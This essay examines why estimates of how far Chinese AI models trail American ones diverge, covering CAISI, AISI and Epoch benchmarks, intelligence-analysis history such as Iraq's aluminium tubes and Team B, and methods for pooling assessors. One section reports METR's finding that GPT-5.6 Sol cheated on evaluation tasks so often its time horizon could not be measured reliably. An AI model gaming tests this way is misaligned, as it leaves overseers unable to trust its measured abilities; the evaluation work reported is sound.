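V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. Each score has a stated margin of error of 28 points. The American frontier gained around 460 points in those eight months, so an error of 28 points would change the lag by only half a month. The margin doesn't account for how the scores might differ with other benchmarks.

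### Two sets of exams

CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science test GPQA-Diamond, because a faulty installation can make a good model look bad. The two organisations therefore agree about V4 Pro when they use the same test, but they chose different benchmarks for their evaluations. NIST notes that on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro is about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's own score for Opus 4.6 is 999, which is 199 points above V4 Pro, so the choice of benchmarks changes V4 Pro's odds of success by a factor of about three.

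Simple averages of CAISI's nine published results show where the gap comes from. (The full calculation also uses older benchmarks.)

| Benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, FrontierScience, GPQA-Diamond and three maths tests | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| All nine, each benchmark weighted equally | 87% | 72% | 14 |
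| All nine, each domain weighted equally | 83% | 63% | 20 |

PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult hacking challenges. CAISI's weighting adds about six points to the gap because ARC-AGI-2, as the only published test of abstract reasoning, counts as much as the three maths tests together.

One explanation for the pattern is that DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro to well-known tests, or that the questions leaked into its training data. ARC-AGI-2's questions are semi-private and CAISI keeps PortBench private, so neither tuning nor leaks would have helped much on those two tests. Another explanation is that the public tests have become too easy. Both models score at least 96% on all three maths tests, which leaves almost no room for a gap.

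A comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, makes tuning less convincing as the main cause. V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on PortBench, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41%. If the 30-point drop is evidence that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public test, the 32-point drop should be evidence that OpenAI did too. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is hard and better separates strong models from weaker ones.

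Test privacy doesn't explain the hacking results either, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on it, more than on any other test. CAISI had found a similar pattern in an earlier Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It scored 93% on a maths test, slightly more than GPT-5, but 40% on the public hacking test Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 74%. Chinese models seem to be weakest at long, multi-step tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is the main evidence for the tuning explanation, because its puzzles are short and V4 Pro still did badly on them.

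Differences in set-up could explain part of the gap on the longer tasks. CAISI matched DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, which shows that the model was running properly. But GPQA-Diamond is a question-and-answer test, so the match doesn't show that CAISI's agent software suited the model. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent and a fixed limit on text, and it acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'. Prompts also affect scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that the Chinese developer had written for its model. CAISI used the prompt, but a tester without it would have reported a weaker model.

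### The case against CAISI's verdict

In a forum discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter uncharitably summarized the result as American models doing best on tests that only the American government can run. The commenter added that a tester could tilt a result just by overlooking more bugs in some models' set-ups than in others', and would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led test had reached the opposite conclusion.

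The first complaint fits PortBench, but not the other two tests with wide gaps. The ARC Prize Foundation, a separate organisation, runs ARC-AGI-2, and anyone can download the hacking challenges. Without PortBench, the gap still averages 36 points across the other two. The complaint about bugs is harder to answer. Outsiders can rerun the public tests on V4 Pro, but they can't inspect how CAISI ran the private one.

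V4 Pro's hacking score is also partly an estimate. CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 challenges and used the fitted curve to estimate its reported score of 32%. Item response theory can score models that haven't attempted every task, much as a teacher can compare students who sat overlapping exams. But with fewer attempts, chance affects the score more, and hacking makes up a fifth of the overall score.

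The most serious objection is that national interest could affect which tests CAISI designs and which results it publishes. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that CAISI had lost two directors since April and asked about press reports that it had been unable to publish some assessments. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration and was asking questions rather than presenting findings. But if officials do hold back reports, the published ones could mislead readers even if each is accurate.

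Some of CAISI's findings went against that interest. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. It also judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of an American model only four months older.

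CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its full set of benchmarks in advance. This rules out one important kind of cheating, in which a tester runs thirty tests and reports the nine that suit it. It doesn't show that the set was balanced, because CAISI had already tested several Chinese models and knew where they were weak.

CAISI soon changed its set of benchmarks too. The overall score in its July report on GLM-5.2 comes from 15 benchmarks, none of which tests abstract reasoning, the domain in which V4 Pro had trailed by 33 points. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, an American model six months older. The lag may have fallen from eight months to six because Chinese developers were catching up, or because CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning. Testing GLM-5.2 on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning benchmark, would help to separate the two explanations.

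### What the other gap figures measure

Britain's AISI tested V4 Pro only on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports its results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. Another estimate, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the Artificial Analysis index. It matches each open model with the earliest closed model that has the same score and counts the months between their releases.

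| Basis of comparison | Closest match for V4 Pro | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, as CAISI reads them | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, simulated attack on a company network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |

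AISI's headline range of four to seven months gives GLM-5.2's lag on two kinds of test, four months on the short tasks and seven on the simulated attacks, rather than a margin of error. V4 Pro's result on the simulated attack falls outside the range, because the model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier itself. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence, partly because it has few of them. A model may also stall halfway because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep to a long plan, and the results don't show which.

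Assessors interpret even the short-task results somewhat differently. AISI calls V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Opus, places V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5, which would allow a lag of up to eight months.

Epoch AI's two figures are average lags for groups of models over time, so neither is an estimate for V4 Pro. The seven-month average, with a range of 4 to 14 months, covers open and closed Chinese models since 2023. The four-month average covers open-weight models from any country since January 2026. Both can be right because they cover different models and periods. Both use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also relies on item response theory but allows some benchmarks to separate models more sharply than others.

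Lags measured with the index still depend on which dates are used. Epoch AI's table gives 145.3 points to a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The first American model with a higher score appears to be OpenAI's o3, which the table lists as published in December 2024 and released in April 2025. The lag is 3.3 months counting from o3's release, or 7.1 months counting from the earlier date. The shorter lag is below Epoch AI's stated minimum of four months, so the institute presumably used other dates or matched the models differently.

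Scores also shift when new results come in. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI put open models three months behind and said the 7-point gap was similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5. In the later table, those two models are only 3.2 points apart.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the definition of a gap matters even when one person does all the calculations. Let $F(t)$ be the best American score at time $t$ and $G(t)$ the best Chinese score. An analyst can look back to when American models had the level that Chinese models have now, or forward to when Chinese models will reach the present American level:

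$$\text{lag}_{\text{back}} = t - F^{-1}(G(t)) \qquad \text{lag}_{\text{forward}} = G^{-1}(F(t)) - t$$

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated a backward lag for K3 of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch AI's index, for which scaling01 had to calculate a provisional K3 score, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months between neighbouring models and 6.1 months between trend lines. The forward lag was 11 months, measured from the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the date when the Chinese trend would match it. This last figure is a forecast and assumes that Chinese progress continues at the same speed.

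The indexes differ largely because of what they count. Agent work and short coding problems, where K3 is strong, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, but that selection also favored K3's strengths, since 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work and none tested hacking. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, early results put K3 behind a seven-month-old American model. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index as a measure of general ability, which is reasonable, but a company choosing a coding assistant might find the Artificial Analysis index more useful.

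A gap expressed as a percentage doesn't measure time. Stanford's AI Index puts the American lead at 2.7%. Earlier editions took such figures from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. If this figure also comes from there and the ratings are near 1,500, the lead is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 1.6% even though the votes were the same.

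Later percentages differ even more. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The 3% is the difference between two scores on one benchmark, LiveBench: 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for an Anthropic model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from the Artificial Analysis index in late November, when the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and the best American one had 65, a gap of 28%. Those scores came after the index changed its methods and new American models were released, so the difference from October may have little to do with Chinese developers doing worse.

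A model's ranking can also fall quickly without the model becoming any less capable. The Korea Times reports that K3 had fallen from third to ninth on that index by mid-September because American companies had released stronger models.

The latest estimates of how many months open-weight models lag need the same care. Tom's Hardware cites Mozilla's September estimate that they were three to six months behind, and reports a forecast that the gap could grow to nine months, based on tighter controls on rented chips and better defences against distillation. The article also cites Epoch AI for a lag of six to seven months in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. That looks like Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability, which is longer than the lag it estimates for open models in general.

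### The joint test of Kimi K3

Assessors can answer the charge of national bias in one way by testing with a partner from another country. A week after K3's release, the American and British institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model but far behind the leading American models.

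| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

(The American ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.)

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning the flaw into an attack. The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted, so its overall hacking score is based only on the 41 tasks in this benchmark. Other models' scores cover more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The institutes therefore gave K3 a wider margin of error, but a margin calculated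 from 41 flaws in one program can't show how K3 would do against a database or a mail server.

Chance is unlikely to explain the largest difference, which is that K3 took full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in about 49%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 about one time in twenty, so K3's true rate on such tasks is probably below 7%. The number of completed network attacks is much less informative. K3 completed one of ten, and the two best models in earlier tests completed six and seven. The 95% intervals overlap, since K3's runs from under 1% to about 45% and the interval for six successes in ten starts at 26%.

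The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which gave those models an advantage they don't have in ordinary use. This is the right comparison for judging the models' skill. But the gap would be smaller for a criminal without such access, because the public American versions may refuse to help, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The joint verdict is much closer to one opinion than to two, because the institutes published one set of results from the same tasks and hosting arrangements. If ExploitBench is misleading about K3, both institutes are wrong. British involvement does make some errors less likely, because a second team can catch scoring mistakes or careless wording, and the British team has less reason to want American models to win.

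The institutes' separate work on GLM-5.2 is better corroboration. CAISI used ExploitBench and its archive of hacking challenges, while AISI used its own 70 short tasks, and both found the model about level with Opus 4.6. The tests were not completely independent, because CAISI ran its agent tests in Inspect, an evaluation program that AISI publishes. AISI also planned to run its usual tests on K3 once Moonshot released the weights, which would provide a separate assessment.

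A model's score can vary between tests even on the same benchmark. CAISI reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in early July, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint report gave 24% two weeks later. The institutes don't explain the difference, but CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect for its own test, and small changes in how an agent runs can affect how far it gets. A three-point difference wouldn't change the verdict on K3, but it would matter when comparing two nearly level models.

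The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 does so much better on general benchmarks than on hacking, because the public versions of American models block the answers a copier would need. Clark thinks K3's unevenness looks like tuning to popular benchmarks. The joint test can't distinguish these explanations because it only measured hacking.

### Three scores from the same attempts

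Two assessors can give the same model different scores even after watching the same attempts. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to find the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time (METR, 2026). METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts where the model cheated.

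| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, so the time horizon must be shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon must be longer. Leaving out the four cheating attempts gives three successes out of six, which puts the horizon at 16 hours.

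Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes were among the most informative. According to R&D World, the interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is the best rule for measuring how much honest work the model will do. This may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have managed the task honestly. Counting cheating as success instead measures how often the model can get a passing mark, which it can do without having the skill the task was meant to test. Both rules depend on METR recognising the cheating.

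The choice of scoring rule would change the model's place in a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos at 11.3 hours, but far ahead of both at 270 hours. Transformer and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) both used the same METR results. The highest of the three values is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and METR did not consider any of them robust.

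The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, as scaling01 estimates, a 24-fold increase would take

$$4 \times \log_2 24 \approx 18\ \text{months}$$

The scoring rule alone could therefore shift the capability estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by more than twice the lag CAISI measured between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier.

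## When disagreement undermines an estimate

An estimate can still be useful when assessors disagree widely. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 24, but all three exceed 8 hours, so an official whose rule applies to models above that limit could act on any of them. If the limit were 40 hours, the official couldn't tell whether the rule applied, because the lowest figure is below the limit and the other two are above it. It would then help to know why the figures differ, since many disagreements shrink once somebody finds the cause.

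### Five causes and their remedies

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantities | DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag of two or eight months, on different benchmarks | Restate both estimates for the same task, date and unit |
| Different evidence | One agency lacks measurements that another has | Share the evidence, then estimate again |
| Different inference from the same evidence | The sites near Tallinn, built against either aircraft or missiles | List what each reading predicts and look for it |
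| Error | The scoring floor behind the first estimate of GPT-5.5's size | Publish the working so that others can correct it |
| Interest | A developer rates its own model | Compare assessors with different stakes, and give more weight to findings against an assessor's interest |

Averaging the estimates is a poor way to resolve most of these disagreements. If two assessors estimated different quantities, the average measures neither, and averaging a sound figure with a mistaken one still leaves half the error. Averaging makes sense for the disagreement that remains after the assessors have matched their definitions, shared their evidence and corrected their errors.

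### Iraq's aluminium tubes

All five causes appeared in a dispute over strong aluminium-alloy tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy (DOE), the government's main centre of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for 81-millimetre artillery rockets, and INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, agreed. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the intelligence on Iraq, describes the dispute.

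The agencies were partly answering different questions. All of them accepted that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and the CIA emphasised this consensus to policymakers. But the DOE was asking what Iraq probably wanted the tubes for.

The analysts also had different evidence. In August 2001 the DOE published the dimensions of Iraq's existing Nasser 81 rocket, which matched the tubes exactly, including wall thickness. The two main rocket analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC) said they never received that report, and they judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. NGIC was the national authority on conventional weapons, so its judgment made the CIA more confident that the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

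The DOE and CIA reached opposite conclusions even from shared evidence. A DOE laboratory found that the tubes could enrich uranium, but so inefficiently that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The DOE pointed out that no country developing a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges. CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was far from ideal.

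Some of the evidence was wrong. In 2001 the DIA compared the tubes with a well-known centrifuge designed by the engineer Gernot Zippe and said the centrifuge's walls were 2.8 millimetres thick, similar to those of Iraq's tubes. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, the true figure was about 1 millimetre, and the mistake got into the NIE of October 2002. The NIE also treated a price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign of a high-priority purchase, but an American manufacturer quoted the DOE $19.27 for tubes without the exacting tolerances that Iraq wanted.

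Interest affected even the DOE, which was right about the tubes. It rejected the theory that they were for centrifuges but still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, partly because of reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to be based on forged documents. Its analyst told the commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

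An easy check could have settled much of this. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The CIA refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, NGIC called this a cover story and the CIA took a similar view. But Iraq would have said they were for rockets whether or not it was true, so the statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed anyone's estimate.

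In the NIE, the agencies split four to two over the tubes. Siding with the CIA and DIA were the agencies that intercept communications and analyse imagery, neither of which specialises in centrifuge rotors. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes and that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme since 1991.

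### What agreement is worth

A majority of four looks stronger than it is if its members rely on each other. Suppose $n$ assessors estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. Adding up the $n$ variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of their average:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{\rho\,(n-1)}{n}\right)$$

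For four independent assessors, $\rho$ is 0 and the typical error of the average is $0.5\sigma$. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the variance is $\sigma^2(0.25 + 0.45) = 0.70\sigma^2$, so the typical error is $0.84\sigma$, only 16% lower than a single assessor's. A hundred such assessors would reduce the error only to $0.78\sigma$, and no number could bring it below $0.77\sigma$.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express this as the number of independent sources that would be equally informative. For the average above, that number is

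$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

which is 1.4 for the four correlated assessors and can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 1.7.

Correlated assessors also look more reliable than they are, because their shared errors don't show up as disagreement. On average, the variance among their answers is only $\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$. With four assessors and a correlation of 0.6, the observed spread is about $0.63\sigma$. An analyst who divided it by the square root of four would report an error of $0.32\sigma$ for the average, when the actual error is 2.6 times as large.

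In the extreme case, every report comes from the same person. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA distributed almost 100 reports on Iraq's mobile biological-weapons plants. They all came from an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had made up his claims, so the number of reports added nothing to the evidence. The WMD Commission also warns that allied intelligence services can falsely corroborate one another when they share reports without identifying the sources. Estimates of Huawei's output carry a milder form of this risk, since SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI start from the same figure for stockpiled memory.

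It is better to pool evidence than conclusions. *Combining Overlapping Information* considers experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. Suppose two analysts share one report and each also has a private one, and every report has an error variance of 1. If each analyst averages their two reports and a reader then averages their estimates, the shared report gets half the weight and the variance is 0.375. Averaging the three reports directly reduces it to 0.333. A reader who thought the analysts were independent would wrongly believe it was 0.25.

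### Pooling and weighting

Random-effects pooling, a method common in medical statistics, allows for the possibility that assessors differ by more than their stated errors. It gives each estimate the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the assessor's stated error and $\tau^2$ the extra variance between assessors, estimated from how much they disagree. As $\tau^2$ grows, the weights become more equal and the combined error increases.

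Suppose three assessors put a capability lag at 4, 6 and 11 months, each with a standard error of one month. Their average is 7 months, and if the stated errors were the only ones, its standard error would be 0.6 months. But the estimates differ by much more than those errors can explain. The usual formula for the variance between assessors gives $\tau^2 = 12$, which raises the standard error to 2.1 months and gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 11 months. Even this interval is too narrow, because three estimates are too few to measure $\tau^2$ well. Allowing for that widens the interval to between −2 and 16 months, so the follower could be slightly ahead or more than a year behind.

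This method works better with a dozen or more estimates, but there are rarely that many for one AI system. It also assumes that the assessors' errors are independent and centre on the truth, so it can't detect a mistake they all share.

Performance weighting, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, treats some assessors as better than others. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser already knows, giving a range for each. Cooke's method gives an expert the weight

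$$w_i \propto C_i \times I_i \quad \text{if } C_i \ge \alpha, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $C_i$ measures calibration, or how well the expert's ranges match the truth, $I_i$ rises as the ranges get narrower, and $\alpha$ is a minimum standard. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten questions and only five contain the answer. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 600 tries, so this one would probably get no weight at all.

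In published applications, performance weights have usually beaten equal weights, but the advantage shrinks on questions that weren't used to set the weights. The evidence is stronger for the method's underlying assumption that some people are consistently better at such judgments. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports on a two-year tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over that period.

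The main difficulty in applying this to AI is finding test questions. Epoch AI had the true cooling capacity for only two of the data centres it estimated, and nobody outside the companies can check most estimates of closed models' sizes. A good record on one kind of question, such as chip output, may also be a poor guide to how well an assessor judges hacking skill.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

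Intelligence agencies rarely check the accuracy of their forecasts, but one Canadian unit did. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts attached numbers to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts later recorded whether each event had happened.

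The results were very good. In 94% of cases the analysts had given the correct outcome the higher probability. The study also used the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0. The analysts scored 0.074, whereas a forecaster who knew only how often such events happened overall, and gave that probability every time, would have scored 0.240.

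The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that changing the analysts' 75% forecasts to 90%, and adjusting the other probabilities in the same way, reduced the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They advise other agencies to study their own records before copying the adjustment.

The sample left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, and other forecasts because the analysts had used words too vague to convert into numbers. Filling these gaps with middling values raised the Brier score to no more than 0.097, so the omissions don't explain the good results.

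Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, were more worried that the questions had been easy. About 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year, and over half earned a nearly perfect score. Experts rated the questions' difficulty only after the outcomes were known, when it is hard to ignore them. A later study by the Canadian researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and found no support for the idea that easy questions explained the forecasters' skill. Skill was as high on the key judgements that agencies put at the front of their reports as on forecasts in general. This only partly addresses the concern, because an important judgement can still be easy.

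An average score also barely reflects the errors that matter most. An analyst who assigned 90% probability to a disastrously wrong claim would add only 0.0005 to the average score across 1,514 forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers make a similar point about forecasters whose only error is failing to predict a world war.

These studies are encouraging about forecasts of near-term political events, but they don't provide an error rate for estimates of AI capability. An estimate of whether a rival's unreleased model can write working exploits concerns the present, and outsiders may never learn whether it was right. Such estimates are much more like the 2002 judgement about the tubes than a forecast of next year's election.

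### Competing teams

Team B was the American government's best-known attempt to improve its estimates by organising a disagreement. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that official estimates had understated Soviet progress, and in 1976 it persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to let outsiders examine the secret data for themselves. Two teams of outsiders studied technical questions and a third studied Soviet objectives.

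The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the technical teams had a real exchange with the government's analysts and made a constructive contribution. But it concluded that the choice of members for the team on Soviet objectives had predetermined that team's result. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the team. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those present and notes that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. All four were hawks on Soviet policy. The agencies made matters worse by sending relatively junior analysts to debate these prominent figures, and details then leaked to the press.

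Three senators added their own views to the committee's report. Gary Hart thought the exercise disguised a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to challenge past estimates should consist of people who disagreed with them, as a similar panel in 1962 might have used sceptics of the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had compared the quality of the two sides' work without judging which side was correct.

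Wallop was right that accuracy matters, and by that measure Team B did badly. The encyclopaedia article *Team B* quotes Garthoff's verdict that virtually all of the team's criticisms proved wrong. But its complaint about earlier estimates had some basis, since in the 1960s the agencies predicted far too few Soviet missile launchers. In an introduction to extracts from the team's report, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the team, arguing that some of the analytical faults it identified persist in American assessments.

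The contrast among the teams suggests that competition works best on questions that evidence can settle. For AI, a competing team could rerun another assessor's tests or redo its chip count. A debate about what a government ultimately intends to do with AI would be much more likely to end like the one over Soviet objectives.

### Footnotes, confidence levels and consensus

Dissenting footnotes preserve a minority view, but readers can overlook them and later authors can leave them out. In its 2002 dissent, INR called the evidence "inadequate to support" the judgement that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That December the CIA analysed Iraq's weapons declaration under a title that included the words "U.S. analysis", but left out the INR and DOE dissents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Analysis of Iraq's Currently Accurate, Full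 and Complete Disclosure* found that one version went to the president before either agency could comment.

The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reports that officials also left out the disagreement when they first presented the tubes to the public in September 2002, when the government needed support for a war. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Both findings can be true, because officials can present analysts' judgements selectively without changing them.

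Confidence levels should show readers how much evidence supports a claim, but in 2002 they did this poorly. The agencies had "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme but "high confidence" that it possessed biological weapons, although the second claim relied largely on Curveball. Verbal probabilities can also mislead. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, President Kennedy's military advisers gave the plan a "fair chance", by which they meant it would probably fail. According to *Value of Precision*, Kennedy resented that they had not expressed their doubt more clearly.

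Agencies can't fix this just by having someone check their reports against a list of standards. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes research in which single raters applied American intelligence standards unreliably, and reliable ratings required at least three people. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock argue that agencies should run experiments to test their methods for improving judgement before relying on them.

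Making assessors agree on one estimate can hide conflicts between their reasons. In 2002 the CIA and the DOE both concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the aluminium tubes, while the DOE thought the tubes were for rockets and relied on the other evidence. Anyone who agreed with the DOE about the tubes, and with the CIA that the other evidence was not enough, should have rejected the shared conclusion. There is still a reasonable case for requiring agreement. A policymaker has to make one decision and may be less able than the specialists to weigh their arguments. Negotiation can also expose errors if agencies have to defend their reasons to one another.

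The phrase "most agencies believe" also weighted every agency equally, whatever its expertise. A consensus estimate is safer if it comes with each assessor's number, main reason and sources. Wallop wanted to go further and have separate teams each make their best case, but policymakers would then have to judge between them.

### Widening the range or picking a side

If assessors still disagree after sharing their evidence, a decision-maker can widen the range to cover them all or trust the one best placed to know. Both are versions of the same calculation. Suppose two assessors give estimates $d$ apart, each with a standard deviation of $s$, and the decision-maker gives the first a probability $w$ of being right. The combined variance is

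$$V = s^2 + w(1-w)\,d^2$$

If the estimates are 4 and 8 months and $s$ is one month, a decision-maker who trusts both assessors equally gets a centre of 6 months and a standard deviation of 2.2 months. If the decision-maker is 90% sure of the assessor who says 8 months, the centre moves to 7.6 months and the standard deviation falls to 1.6 months.

People who favour widening can point out that the better-placed assessor is hard to recognise at the time. In 2002 the DOE had the best nuclear expertise, but NGIC was the official authority on rockets and more agencies supported the CIA. The DOE was also wrong about the programme as a whole. Long disagreement between competent assessors is some evidence that nobody has decisive information.

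However, widening an estimate when assessors disagree lets a poorly informed assessor, or one with an interest in the outcome, make any estimate look uncertain. It could also have obscured how strong the rocket explanation was, since the DOE had matched the dimensions exactly and NGIC didn't know the rocket's measurements. At Tallinn, the Army and the Air Force disputed the CIA's view for years, but the evidence against their position kept growing.

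A sensible compromise is to start with the wide range and trust one assessor more only for a reason that concerns the disputed step. The DOE's knowledge of the rocket's dimensions was a good reason to trust it about the tubes, but not about uranium from Niger. Similarly, an assessor who has seen a developer's training records deserves more trust about the size of that developer's training run than about what a foreign rival has built.

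### A test in five steps

A decision-maker can check whether a disagreement makes an estimate unusable by asking five questions in order:

1. Do the estimates concern the same quantity, at the same date and under the same conditions? If not, convert them or choose the one that fits the decision.
2. Which sources do they share? Count estimates that depend on the same source as closer to one than to several.
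3. Do their intervals overlap? If not, look for a mistake or an understated uncertainty.
4. Is there a known error in any of them? Correct it, or drop the estimate if nobody can.
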